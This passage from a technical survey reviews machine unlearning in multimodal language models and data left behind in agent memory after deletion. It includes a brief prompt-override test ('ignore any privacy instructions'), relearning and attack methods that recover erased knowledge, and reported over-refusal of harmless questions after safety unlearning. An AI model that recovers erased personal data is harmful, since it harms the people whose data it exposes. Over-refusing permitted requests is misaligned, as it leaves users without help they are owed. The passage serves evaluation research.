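| 3 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 25 | 1 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.64 | 0 | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4 | 1 | +0.001 | +0.001 |

For weight 1, forgetting adds 0.08 and the retained examples subtract 0.02. Weight 2 matters more to the retained examples, so the mask blocks its forgetting change, which would have cancelled two thirds of the protective change. Multiplying each weight's change by its gradients and adding the results approximates the effect on each loss. With the mask, the forget loss rises by 0.044 instead of 0.096, and the retain loss falls by 0.100 instead of 0.066. In this step, the mask therefore roughly halves the forgetting but protects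 the retained examples better.

Weights 4 and 5 show two limits of the rule. Forgetting and retaining both push weight 4 upwards, so they don't conflict, but squaring removes the signs, so the mask still blocks the forgetting update. Weight 5 hardly matters to either set, but the mask still lets it change because the rule considers only the ratio of its importance to the two sets. The mask is also computed from the original model, so it may fit less well as training changes the weights.

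Huo and colleagues tested MMUnlearner on planted profiles from MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR, allowing any part of the model to change. Most figures are accuracy before and after unlearning, but the scores for typed answers on CLEAR are ROUGE-L.

| Benchmark and model | Forgotten people, picture questions | Retained people, picture questions | Forgotten people, typed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.8% → 31.2% | 45.2% → 44.2% | 38.4% → 34.2% |
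| MLLMU-Bench, Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.2% → 44.0% | 56.0% → 56.0% | 55.0% → 54.4% |
| CLEAR, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 63.3% → 36.2% | 54.0% → 46.6% | 0.367 → 0.348 |
| CLEAR, Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.0% → 50.0% | 70.9% → 70.9% | 0.116 → 0.123 |

In one example, the unlearned model called an architect in a picture a marine biologist, but still gave her correct birth year when the question used her name. Models trained with the four standard losses still gave the correct profession but got the birth year wrong. Training ran on A800 GPUs at full precision and took two passes through the data for LLaVA. Huo and colleagues do not report how long it took.

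The weakest result is LLaVA on CLEAR, where the model lost 7.4 points on people it was supposed to remember. Huo and colleagues treat all their CLEAR results with caution, because small changes in the settings could reduce accuracy to zero. They suspect that the benchmark's generated pictures of each person don't look enough like the same person. On MLLMU-Bench, forgetting is incomplete. LLaVA still correctly answers about two thirds as many picture questions about the people it was supposed to forget as it did before unlearning, though some of those answers will be lucky multiple-choice guesses.

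Restricting the method to the vision encoder reduced accuracy on pictures of real celebrities from 47.4% to 38.3%. Accuracy was 46.5% when only the language model and connecting layer could change. Huo and colleagues attributed the larger drop to the protected set, which contained no real-world pictures when they calculated the mask.

### Supervising the visual features

Wang and colleagues also aim to make the model forget a person's face but keep the facts about them, but they freeze the language model and train only the visual parts. The usual loss compares the model's final answer with a target answer. They argue that this works poorly here because the training signal must pass back through the whole frozen language model and is weak by the time it reaches the visual encoder.

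Their solution, Visual Knowledge Distillation (VKD), adds a signal at the point where the visual parts end. A copy of the original model acts as a teacher. For each retained picture $x$, the loss compares the features leaving the connecting layer in the two models:

$$L_{\text{VKD}} = \big\|P_w(E_w(x)) - P_0(E_0(x))\big\|^2$$

Here $E$ is the encoder and $P$ is the connecting layer. The subscript $w$ marks the model being trained, and 0 marks the original. If a retained picture shows Ruth Pellow's neighbour, the penalty keeps the neighbour's features close to their original values, but it does not apply to Ruth Pellow's own photograph.

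The procedure starts by pruning neurons, the individual units of the network. For each neuron, Wang and colleagues average the absolute strength of its response over the forgotten pictures, divide that by its response to everything they want to keep, and switch the neuron off if the ratio exceeds a threshold. They then calculate a mask $m$ much as MMUnlearner does. Finally, they train the remaining network on

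$$-1.25\,m\odot L(F_{\text{pic}}) + L(F_{\text{typed}}) + L(R_{\text{pic}}) + L(R_{\text{typed}}) + 0.3\,L_{\text{VKD}}$$

where $\odot$ means that the mask applies weight by weight. Pruning and masking concentrate on the deeper layers of the encoder, and within them on the feed-forward blocks, where earlier research had located much of the knowledge about objects.

On MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on picture questions fell from 45.8% to 29.8% for forgotten people and from 45.2% to 45.0% for retained people. Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 55.2% to 42.8% for forgotten people and stayed at 56.0% for retained people. On CLEAR, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 34.2% for forgotten people, but it also fell by 4.4 points for retained people. Qwen2-VL's fell from 67.0% to 48.7% for forgotten people, with no drop for retained people. Freezing the language model cut the time for one pass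 through the data by more than half on an RTX 4090 GPU, and the extra loss added little time.

The experiments in which Wang and colleagues removed parts of the method show how much protection the visual parts need. These are accuracies on picture questions for LLaVA on MLLMU-Bench:

| What they trained | Forgotten people | Retained people | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 45.8% | 45.2% | 47.4% |
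| Visual parts, unprotected | 15.8% | 20.5% | 19.8% |
| Visual parts with the mask | 33.2% | 39.1% | 40.5% |
| Visual parts with the VKD loss | 30.8% | 40.7% | 44.8% |
| Visual parts with both | 29.8% | 45.0% | 46.9% |

Without the mask or the VKD loss, the method ruined the model's recognition of everyone, including people it was meant to remember. Wang and colleagues say the VKD loss also helps the model forget, and it does when the mask is used. Without the mask, adding the loss nearly doubled accuracy on the people the model was meant to forget, mostly because it repaired the general damage.

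They also report that VKD forgets more than MMUnlearner, by 1.4 points on LLaVA and 1.2 on Qwen2-VL. Its advantage in preserving knowledge of the people the model should remember is less certain. For Qwen2-VL on MLLMU-Bench, they measured 52.6% for MMUnlearner, but Huo and colleagues measured 56.0%, the same as VKD's score.

Wang and colleagues leave out the image when they ask a typed question, so the question goes straight to the frozen language model and the answer shouldn't change. Yet accuracy on typed questions about the forgotten people fell from 38.4% to 24.0% with unprotected training, and to 35.8% with the full method. Huo and colleagues report a similar fall, from 38.4% to 33.0%, after changing only the encoder. Perhaps the test code attaches a blank image to typed questions, or something outside the visual parts changed as well. If typed questions do bypass the visual parts, the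 two typed terms in the VKD loss have no effect. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the typed scores are weak evidence that these methods separate knowledge of people's faces from knowledge of facts about them.

### Telling a person from a lookalike

Making a model forget one face tends to damage its recognition of similar faces. In *AUVIC*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this by using gradient ascent to make LLaVA-1.5 forget Donald Trump. The model's recognition of Trump fell from 93% to 3%, but it recognised Joe Biden in only 11% of pictures and Boris Johnson in 23%. It still recognised Taylor Swift well.

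One method trains two networks against each other. A small *generator* searches for slight changes to a picture that make the model more likely to name the target person. The model then learns not to name that person even in the altered picture. Alternating between the two forces the model to forget the features that identify the person, not just particular photographs.

The generator receives a summary of the picture from a frozen image encoder and passes it through three layers to produce a pattern $\delta$ of the same size as the picture. The altered picture is $x' = x + \delta$. No colour value may move by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for a person to notice. With $w$ for the model's trainable weights and $\phi$ for the generator's, the objective is

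$$\min_w \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{keep}} + \beta L_{\text{same}}\right]$$

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathrm{BCE}\big(z_{\text{target}}(x'),\,\text{low}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{keep}} = \sum_{c} g_c\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(z_c(x'),\,\text{high}\big)$$

$$L_{\text{same}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(\cdot\mid x')\,\|\,p_w(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which penalises wrong answers to a yes-or-no question. The score $z_{\text{target}}$ is the highest the model gives to any token of the target's name, so $L_{\text{forget}}$ is large when the model still names the person. The generator is trained to raise $L_{\text{forget}}$ and the model to lower it. $L_{\text{keep}}$ rewards the model for continuing to recognise a list of protected people $c$, each with a weight $g_c$. $L_{\text{same}}$ keeps the model's answers to the altered and original pictures close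 together. The trainable weights are small additions to the vision encoder, and everything else stays frozen.

To choose whom to protect, Chen and colleagues had a GPT model list public figures. They compared the embedding of each name with that of the target's name, added some random noise, and kept the closest matches. This is an odd method because the damage they had measured followed the similarity of faces. Two politicians may be close by both measures, but a private person's lookalikes could have any names, and no language model could list them.

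For testing, they built VCUBench from pictures of public figures. It has portraits of the target, portraits of other people, group photographs with the target and group photographs without, each with twenty questions. They kept only pictures in which the original LLaVA-1.5 had identified people correctly. Two scores matter most. One is the share of group photographs in which the model fails to name the target, and the other is the share of other people it still names correctly. Averaged over six targets, the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

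| Method | Target not named in groups | Others still named |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 67.7% | 30.1% |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 77.4% | 33.0% |
| Training on "I don't know" answers | 49.9% | 55.9% |
| AUVIC | 97.0% | 75.3% |

When asked to name everyone in a photograph of Biden and Trump, the model answered "Joe Biden and a man with blonde hair", as a model that had never learned Trump's face might. With Trump as the target, removing the generator lowered the forget score from 93.6% to 83.2% and the score for other people from 83.2% to 60.4%. Choosing the protected people without the random selection step also lowered both scores. Training ran on three RTX 4090 GPUs, and the paper gives no running time.

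The original model had identified the people in the test pictures, so a score of 75.3% means that unlearning one person removed roughly a quarter of the correct identifications of others. That is the method's main failure, even though every alternative in the table did worse. After Single Image Unlearning, which Chen and colleagues ran only on Trump, the model failed to recognize his portraits slightly more often than after AUVIC (100% against 97.9%), but it correctly identified only 63.5% of the other people, compared with 83.2% after AUVIC. The misnaming of Melania Trump was evidently not an isolated case. VCUBench doesn't use text-only questions to test for facts about the target, but the model should still be able to give those facts because AUVIC leaves the language model frozen.

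### A noise picture as the teacher

*Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model, with the image hidden, as a low-compute substitute for a model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten.

Telling a model in the prompt to forget the person does little when the face is still visible. On MLLMU-Bench, LLaVA-1.5-7B's ROUGE-L score for the forgotten people fell only from 0.571 to 0.458 with the most effective of three instructions. The score dropped to 0.109 when Chen and colleagues also interfered with the picture. Their method, VGID, therefore replaces the photograph with random noise, adds an instruction to refuse, and records how the original model responds:

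$$\pi_T(y\mid x,q) = \pi_0\big(y\mid \text{noise},\,[\text{instruction};\,q]\big)$$

The model in training sees the real photograph $x$ and the plain question $q$, and learns to respond as this teacher did:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_w(\cdot\mid x,q)\big) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi_w\big)$$

The second term keeps the model's answers to retained questions close to the original ones. Unlike gradient ascent, this method gives the model a definite answer to move towards, so it is less likely to end up producing gibberish. The teacher is still an imperfect substitute for a model that was never exposed to the data, because it has been instructed to refuse and also can't see the person's coat or the street behind her.

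On LLaVA-1.5-7B, when 5% of the people were to be forgotten, ROUGE-L fell from 0.571 to 0.200 for forgotten people and from 0.496 to 0.441 for retained people. Building the behaviour into the weights also made it harder to undo through prompting. When a user told the model to ignore any privacy instructions, ROUGE-L for forgotten people rose only to 0.220. The method had less effect on the benchmark's held-out questions about the forgotten people, where ROUGE-L fell from 0.212 to 0.151 and multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 37.5% to 35.0%.

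The method failed on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Multiple-choice accuracy fell by 13 points for forgotten people, from 63.3% to 50.0%, but by 23 points for retained people, from 66.5% to 43.7%. Fill-in-the-blank accuracy for retained people dropped from 16.2% to 1.0%. The term meant to protect retained people did not prevent these losses, and the paper's claim of competitive utility doesn't hold for this model.

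### Harmful answers and harmless questions

When unlearning targets dangerous content, the model can keep recognising what is in the picture. It should refuse to answer "How do I make this?" about a photograph of a gun, but a model that learns to refuse based on the wording alone will wrongly refuse the same question about a canoe.

*SAFEERASER* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is an unlearning benchmark with 3,000 images and 28,800 question-and-answer pairs on illegal activity, weapons, violence, hate speech, sex and privacy. Before unlearning, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave harmful answers to 64.5% of the unseen harmful questions. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and training on refusals each cut this to below 2%. But when Chen and colleagues paired questions from the forget set with harmless pictures, the refusal rate was 100% for all four methods. The refusal rate apparently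 includes meaningless replies, since gradient ascent never produced an actual refusal to a harmful question.

Their remedy, *prompt decoupling*, adds a third group of training examples, $D_{\text{PD}}$, to the forget and retain sets. It combines the wording of the harmful questions with harmless pictures and the original model's helpful answers:

$$-\alpha L(F,w) + \beta L(R,w) + \gamma L(D_{\text{PD}},w)$$

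The same words now appear with both outcomes, so the model has to use the picture to decide. Across the four methods and two sizes of LLaVA, the refusal rate for harmless questions fell from at or near 100% to between 27% and 32%. These are falls of 66 to 73 points, although the paper's abstract gives the improvement as 79.5%. Harmful answers stayed rare, at under 4% of unseen questions. Gradient difference alone cut the 7B model's average on general image benchmarks from 64.4 to 26.1, and adding prompt decoupling raised it to 50.7. Training on refusals hardly affected that average, with or without the extra examples.

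A model that refuses more than a quarter of these harmless questions would still frustrate its users, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the problem remains. The results are also sensitive to the loss weights. They trained for seven epochs on two H20 GPUs, with a weight of 0.5 on forgetting and 0.75 on each of the other terms. When they raised the forgetting weight to 1.5 and lowered the others to 0.25, models trained with gradient difference and KL minimisation again refused every harmless question, and their accuracy on a science benchmark fell to zero.

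## How tests of multimodal forgetting can mislead

Papers on new unlearning methods usually report that their methods outperform gradient difference, one of the oldest losses. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retested nine methods on two models under stricter conditions, and gradient difference ranked first on one model and second on the other. The paper's benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits that both models already knew something about. It is designed to avoid three faults in earlier tests: scoring a model on the same pictures it trained on, using fine-tuning to teach it the facts it will later unlearn, and using the same training settings for every method.

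### Familiar pictures

Chew and colleagues reviewed eight earlier multimodal benchmarks. Five score a model on the same examples it trained on during unlearning, and the other three only partly separate training examples from test examples. A method can therefore pass by making the model fail on particular photographs. Guang and colleagues exposed this weakness by replacing those photographs with others of the same people.

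GEMMU uses five pictures of each person or thing for unlearning, then tests with ten others and reworded questions. In a representative run, the method did worse on the new pictures than on the training pictures, with the model's answers showing more knowledge of the forgotten targets and less of the retained ones. This gap was much larger for picture questions than for text questions, presumably because a landmark can look very different from one photograph to the next while its name stays the same.

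### Planted facts and pre-trained facts

To compare pre-trained facts with facts planted by fine-tuning, Chew and colleagues paired real faces with invented people and real landmarks with invented ones, and fine-tuned the models on the invented facts. Under NPO with identical settings, accuracy on the planted facts collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on the pre-trained facts fell much more slowly in both models.

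They also give a mathematical reason to expect a difference. Suppose that a model's score on the target has to fall by $\gamma$, and that moving the weights by one unit of distance changes this score by at most $K$. The weights must then move at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that such a move can improve retained knowledge at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$ per unit, but brings a penalty of at least $\mu/2$ times the squared distance. Then

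$$\text{loss of retained knowledge} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

which is positive as long as $\varepsilon_0 < \mu\gamma/2K$. With invented values of $K=2$, $\mu=5$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.1$, lowering the target score by 0.4 costs at least 0.08 in retained knowledge, and lowering it by 0.8 costs at least 0.36. For planted facts the cost can be zero, because the developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning.

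This argument depends mostly on the squared penalty, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Going back to the old weights would also erase every retained fact that the same fine-tuning had planted. The calculation leaves out that loss because it measures retained knowledge from the old weights. It therefore explains why planted facts might be easier to remove, but it doesn't prove that removing pre-trained facts must damage a real model.

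Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) had reported a much larger difference in *PULSE*. They ran gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO on LLaVA-1.5-13B. Removing 50 planted people lowered the model's score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, by at most about 10%, while removing 20 celebrities it knew from pre-training lowered the score by over 90%. They suggest that pre-training links a celebrity to many other things, so the model can't forget the celebrity without losing those too.

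Some of that difference may come from the set-up. Kawakami and colleagues mention LoRA only for the planted facts, not for the celebrities. If the celebrity runs changed all the weights instead of LoRA's small added set, they could have done more damage. GEMMU uses LoRA throughout. One method it tests, SCRUB, pushes the model away from its original answers on forget examples only. SCRUB cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on pictures of forgotten targets from 88.8% to 3.1%, while accuracy on retained targets fell only from 86.7% to 84.1%. Pre-trained knowledge is probably harder to remove, but a 90% loss of general ability isn't inevitable.

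The PULSE experiments also show how a general benchmark can miss damage to knowledge close to the unlearning target. In one run, gradient ascent lowered accuracy on pictures of forgotten people from 78.0% to 9.6%, while the MMBench score fell only from 75.1% to 71.1%. But the model had mostly stopped answering questions about people. Accuracy on pictures of the retained people fell from 70.0% to 14.8%, and on typed questions, accuracy fell more for the retained people than for the forgotten ones.

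### One learning rate for every method

Five of the eight benchmarks use the same settings for every method, and Chew and colleagues show that the choice of settings can decide which method wins. They compared KL minimisation with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal response to the examples it should forget. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, they varied the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. At $10^{-5}$, RMU won clearly and KL minimisation seemed to do nothing. At $5\times10^{-5}$, KL minimisation won by a wide margin.

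GEMMU therefore tries several settings for each method and chooses among them using only the training pictures. Some of the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on multiple-choice questions with new pictures or new wording are below. The rank is also based on fill-in-the-blank and free-text questions.

| Method | Forgotten, picture | Forgotten, typed | Retained, picture | Rank of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 88.8% | 86.3% | 86.7% | – |
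| SCRUB | 3.1% | 41.2% | 84.1% | 1 |
| Gradient difference | 13.9% | 31.1% | 56.7% | 2 |
| RMU | 2.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 4 |
| MANU | 49.7% | 35.6% | 76.3% | 5 |
| KL minimisation | 88.8% | 86.1% | 86.8% | 7 |
| NPO | 68.6% | 66.2% | 65.4% | 9 |

MANU, a newer method that switches off neurons associated with the target, beat gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench but ranks below it on GEMMU for both models. RMU left the typed answers almost intact, so it suits only requests to forget a face. Chew and colleagues conclude that no method solves the task, and the table supports this conclusion. Gradient difference, for instance, lost 30 points on pictures of things the model was supposed to remember.

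The new ranking also has weaknesses. For six of the eight methods that have a learning rate, the best value on Qwen3-VL-8B was the highest one tried. KL minimisation is one of the six, so it may have failed only because the search did not include higher rates. The ranking subtracts the average forget score from the average retain score, so a method can score higher by teaching the model more about the retained targets. Gradient difference raised LLaVA's accuracy on typed fill-in-the-blank questions about these targets from 65.8% to 87.5%, because it trains on the same facts as the test, worded differently.

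The formula also treats a forget score of zero as ideal, although a model never exposed to the target would get about 25% right by guessing among four options. Scores of 2.5% and 3.1% mean the model is avoiding the right answer or no longer giving a usable one, unlike a model that was never exposed.

### A broken model with a good score

In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B and two related models on 1,000 questions from either MMBench or ScienceQA, a science test. They chose 100 of the questions as the forget set and trained a second copy of each model on the other 900. They measured forgetting against this second copy and counted a forgetting score only if the experiment passed three checks.

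The first is that the original model $M$ learned something that the reference $M^*$ didn't. With FA for accuracy on the forget set and RA for accuracy on the retain set, they require

$$\mathrm{FA}(M)-\mathrm{FA}(M^*) \ge 0.15, \qquad |\mathrm{RA}(M)-\mathrm{RA}(M^*)| \le 0.03$$

and no copies of forget questions in the retain set. MMBench repeats its questions with the options in different orders, so its 4,377 rows contain only 1,175 different questions. A random split puts a copy of about half the forget questions into the retain set, and the model then trains on what it is supposed to forget. MLLMU-Bench failed this check under their training recipe. The original model got 18.9% of the forget questions right and the reference 6.2%, which leaves little room to tell one unlearning method from another. Longer training on fewer profiles produced a much larger gap, so the fault lies partly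 in the recipe.

The second check is whether the scoring program can distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Khan and colleagues tested a lenient program that looked for the correct letter anywhere in the reply. It gave a model 0.87 when the prompt left out the answer options, and gave the same model 0.84 when they set it to look for a wrong letter instead. Scoring by word overlap had a similar fault on the MLLMU-Bench profiles, because any two biographies share much of their wording.

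The third assumption is that the training code does what its developer intended. Khan and colleagues reintroduced two realistic bugs. One limited training to a single pass over the data, and the other trained the model to predict the question as well as the answer. Both runs finished without an error message, but the model had memorised almost nothing, so any unlearning method would have seemed to work.

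A model can pass all three checks and then break during unlearning. To catch this, Khan and colleagues measure how far an unlearned model $\hat M$ ends up from the reference:

$$D = |\mathrm{FA}(\hat M)-\mathrm{FA}(M^*)| + |\mathrm{RA}(\hat M)-\mathrm{RA}(M^*)|$$

The first two rows below are their figures for LLaVA on MMBench, and the last two models are invented. The broken model answers "A" to every question, so it scores about 25% if each question has four options.

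| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Distance $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Original, no unlearning | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Careful unlearning | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Broken model | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.27 |

The broken model ranks first by a wide margin if the measure is lowest forget accuracy, but it does far worse than the unchanged model if the measure is distance from the reference. The reference gets 81% of the forget questions right because general knowledge and the other 900 questions are enough to answer them, so a score of 25% is a sign of damage.

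Real methods produce the same pattern. Training on random wrong answers gave the lowest forget accuracy at every learning rate, but at the highest rate the model's distance from the reference was 1.49. A distance that large means its forget and retain accuracies add up to at most about 0.28. Of the 234 unlearned models in the main study, 64 had a retain accuracy below 0.70, which Khan and colleagues count as collapse. Among these, a lower forget accuracy went with a greater distance from the reference, while among the other 170 it usually went with a smaller one.

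Even a small distance from the reference doesn't show that the unlearned model works like it. Of those 170 models, 132 were closer to the reference's accuracy than the original model was, but 159 were further from the reference's internal activations. The second result is hard to interpret because each setting had only one reference, and two references trained with different random seeds might also have quite different activations.

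Changing the order of the answer options gave more direct evidence. Khan and colleagues trained LLaVA on each question with its options in several orders, so that it would learn the answer's content instead of its letter. After unlearning on ScienceQA, the models gave correct answers in every other order for 25% of the questions they had apparently forgotten, compared with 6% for the reference. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, so the problem doesn't appear everywhere.

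### Repeated requests

Most tests remove everything at once, but a company would receive removal requests over months or years. Kawakami and colleagues split their 50 planted people into five groups of ten and unlearned the groups one after another. By the fifth round, the model had lost almost all its accuracy on retained people and on MMBench. Unlearning the same 50 people in a single round did far less damage to its general abilities.

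In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 127 well-known entities in nine classes, from animals and plants to films and corporations. They made four successive removals from two sizes of LLaVA-1.6 and from Qwen3-VL-4B. After the first removal by gradient ascent, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA had a forget score of 0.38 on the first group. After the fourth, its score on that group was 0.01.

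This doesn't mean that the forgotten knowledge came back. GPT-4o awards the full two points only for a sensible refusal that reveals nothing, and it gives zero both for a correct answer and for gibberish. The retain scores suggest that the models were producing gibberish. The benchmark includes only questions that the original LLaVA models answered correctly, but a single removal by any of the four standard methods cut the retain scores to between 0.12 and 0.24, so the models were already badly damaged before later removals damaged them further.

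Li and colleagues blame the collapse on lost alignment between the modalities, meaning that the visual features are no longer in a form the language model can use. They unlearned once with the visual parts frozen and once with the language model frozen, and performance collapsed both times. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the distance between the average visual feature and the average language feature also grew by 5% to 9%. They call this proof, which is too strong, because damage to either part alone would produce the same collapse. In one of their examples, LLaVA writes repetitive nonsense, which suggests damage to the language model. Lee and colleagues had also found that text-only models deteriorate under successive requests, even though they have no visual features to misalign.

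LUMoE leaves the original model's weights unchanged. For each request, the developer trains a small add-on that makes the model refuse questions about the targets. A separate commercial model, GLM-4V-Plus, acts as a router. It identifies the entity in each picture and question and checks the name against a list of forgotten ones. If the name is on the list, the system switches on the matching add-on. Otherwise the original model answers. On the smaller LLaVA, forget scores stayed at 0.95 or higher and retain scores at 0.88 or higher, however many requests had come before.

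LUMoE only suppresses knowledge, which remains available to anyone who obtains the original weights. Its scores also benefit from a measure that rewards refusals, because the four standard methods don't train models to refuse. Its performance depends heavily on the router. With Qwen3-VL-4B as the router, the retain score for the second group fell from 0.88 to 0.64. Li and colleagues tested LUMoE only on famous entities. To hide information about Ruth Pellow, the router would first have to recognise her face, and the operator would have to keep her name on a list.

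The longest sequence is in Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ICU-Bench*, who planted 1,000 fictitious medical reports and labour contracts and then made 100 removal requests, each covering seven people. Some test images have the private detail blacked out, so that the model can't simply read the answer off the page. Gradient ascent and NPO became unstable or broke the models by the twentieth request. After the hundredth, three of the other methods gave these accuracies on picture questions:

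| Model and method | Forgotten people | Retained people | General image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 89.1% | 88.1% | 76.8% |
| Gradient difference | 25.3% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| MANU | 21.8% | 25.2% | 10.3% |
| MMUnlearner | 33.3% | 42.7% | 68.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 65.8% | 67.2% | 69.3% |
| Gradient difference | 34.2% | 41.2% | 63.6% |
| MANU | 24.2% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
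| MMUnlearner | 32.5% | 57.3% | 12.1% |

MANU has the lowest forget scores because it ruined both models. The MMUnlearner result on LLaVA is more misleading, because the model kept most of its accuracy on the retained documents but could hardly answer ordinary questions about images. This is the reverse of what happened in PULSE.

Wang and colleagues also retested models on people from earlier unlearning requests. Their measure of rebound averages the rises in accuracy between checkpoints and counts each fall as zero. If accuracy goes from 30% to 36% and then to 28%, the average rebound is 3 points, even though accuracy ends lower than it started. By the hundredth request, the average rebound was 5.45 points with MMUnlearner and 2.61 with KL minimisation. It was under 0.4 with gradient difference and MANU, but those models' replies had become much less readable. These averages show that forgetting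 is unstable, but they don't measure how much information had returned by the end.

### Brief further training

If a model has really lost some information, a little extra training shouldn't bring back much more than that training contains. Wang and colleagues tested this for VKD, their method that changes only a model's visual parts, by retraining unlearned models on 20% of the forgotten picture data. Before the retraining, VKD and MMUnlearner looked equally good, with accuracy on the forgotten people at 29.3% and 29.1%. After five passes, accuracy had risen by 1.3 points for VKD (to 30.6%), 4.3 points for MANU and 8.3 points for MMUnlearner (to 37.4%).

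In *OFFSIDE*, Zheng and colleagues retrained their models after unlearning, using corrected facts about the footballers without repeating the rumours. GPT-4o scored how well the replies matched the forget set, on a stated scale of 1 to 10. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 9.86 before unlearning, and a model never shown the rumours scored 3.67. KL minimisation lowered the score to 0.57, which is below the scale's minimum, and retraining raised it to 4.55. Training the model to prefer refusals lowered the score to 1.59, and retraining raised it to 8.23.

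Zheng and colleagues conclude that the methods only conceal the rumours. Their design can't fully support this, because the corrected data reteaches the answers to eight of the 14 questions about each forgotten picture, such as the player's name and height. If the model got full marks on those eight and scored like the never-exposed model on the other six, it would average about 7.3. By this rough estimate, some of the rumours probably did return after refusal training, but relearned facts could account for all of the rise after KL minimisation. Giving the never-exposed model the same retraining would show how much of each rise comes from relearned facts.

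Adversarial inputs can also bring back visual knowledge that unlearning has suppressed, and *UnLOK-VQA* (2024) was an early benchmark that tested for this.

### What a credible result needs

These experiments suggest seven checks, roughly in the order in which an experimenter would run them:

1. Before unlearning, the original model knows the target, a never-exposed reference doesn't, and the retain set contains no copies of the forget questions.
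2. The scoring program gives low marks to deliberately wrong answers, and the training code produces the memorisation it is supposed to.
3. Each method gets its own search over training settings, and the best value isn't at the edge of the range.
4. The test uses new pictures and new wording, and asks about each fact both with a picture and with a typed name.
5. The forget score lands near the reference's score instead of near zero, while accuracy holds up on similar people and on general image questions.
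6. Earlier targets stay forgotten, and the model stays usable, after many later requests.
7. Brief retraining, reordered options and adversarial inputs recover no more from the unlearned model than from the reference.

No single experiment can currently run all seven tests on the facts that matter most, which are those learned in pre-training. Training a reference model that never saw the facts is practical only for planted facts, which are probably easier to remove. A method therefore needs one set of results on planted facts, to show that it comes close to the reference, and another on pre-trained facts, to show that it still works when the knowledge is harder to isolate.

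## What remains in an agent's memory after a record is deleted

Forgetting is easier to test in an agent's memory than in a model's weights, because it takes little compute to rerun the same agent without a particular message and see how it behaves when it has never seen that message. Such tests show that an agent can often repeat the contents of a deleted message because other records already contain them.

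### How one message becomes many records

Besides the summary and profile that repeat the neighbour's message about Ruth Pellow, the memory may hold an extracted fact, an embedding of each text, and the cached result of any search that used the address. An agent that has ordered several cards for the neighbour may also save the steps as a reusable skill, with Skerrow as the default delivery town.

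Ameur and colleagues measured how often such copying happens. They planted 35 secrets in conversations and had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write the memories. It copied the exact secret into a derived record in 14 cases and the secret's topic in 22. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a larger set of conversations, an attacker who had every file recovered 67 of 71 secrets after the original messages had become unreadable. The larger model may simply have written more complete memories.

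Storage systems can also keep copies of a deleted record. Databases can keep deleted rows in free space, vector indexes may mark an embedding as deleted without removing it, and backups still contain the record. Ameur and colleagues also found that version 2.2.1 of mem0, an open-source memory layer, writes the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. Reading these copies requires access to the files, whereas anyone who can talk to the agent can exploit a surviving summary.

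### Fading, hiding and deleting

Much of what the literature calls forgetting does not delete the record. Some systems imitate the human forgetting curve by giving old or rarely used memories a lower weight in searches. *Always-On Agents* points out that the record remains and the right query can still retrieve it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes two variations. ScrapMem stores memories as scrapbook pages and lowers the resolution of the older ones. Kumiho keeps every version of a memory but leaves outdated versions out of ordinary searches, so that an auditor can still see the full history.

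Hiding a record is suitable when a fact has changed. If Ruth Pellow moves again, the agent should stop using the old town, but a record of when she moved may be worth keeping. Hiding is less suitable for an erasure request. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, accepts hiding as a form of deletion if the record never enters the model's prompt again. That stops the agent from repeating the record, but anyone who copies the database can still read it.

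Real deletion also fails if it removes only the raw record. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) reports that, in both models tested, deleting only the raw record left as much of its information in the summaries as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summary from cleaned text, deleting it, or replacing it with a redaction marker each brought the measured residue to zero.

### A deleted code and a surviving summary

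In AfterDeleteBench, where Saleh and colleagues pair each exposed agent with a never-exposed twin, every test uses an invented user profile with background facts and a secret code. The software builds a summary of the records before it deletes the message that contains the code. Each agent then gets one direct question of the form "What is my access code?", and only an exact answer counts. If $R_i$ is 1 when the code for profile $i$ comes out and 0 otherwise, the recovery gap over $N$ profiles is

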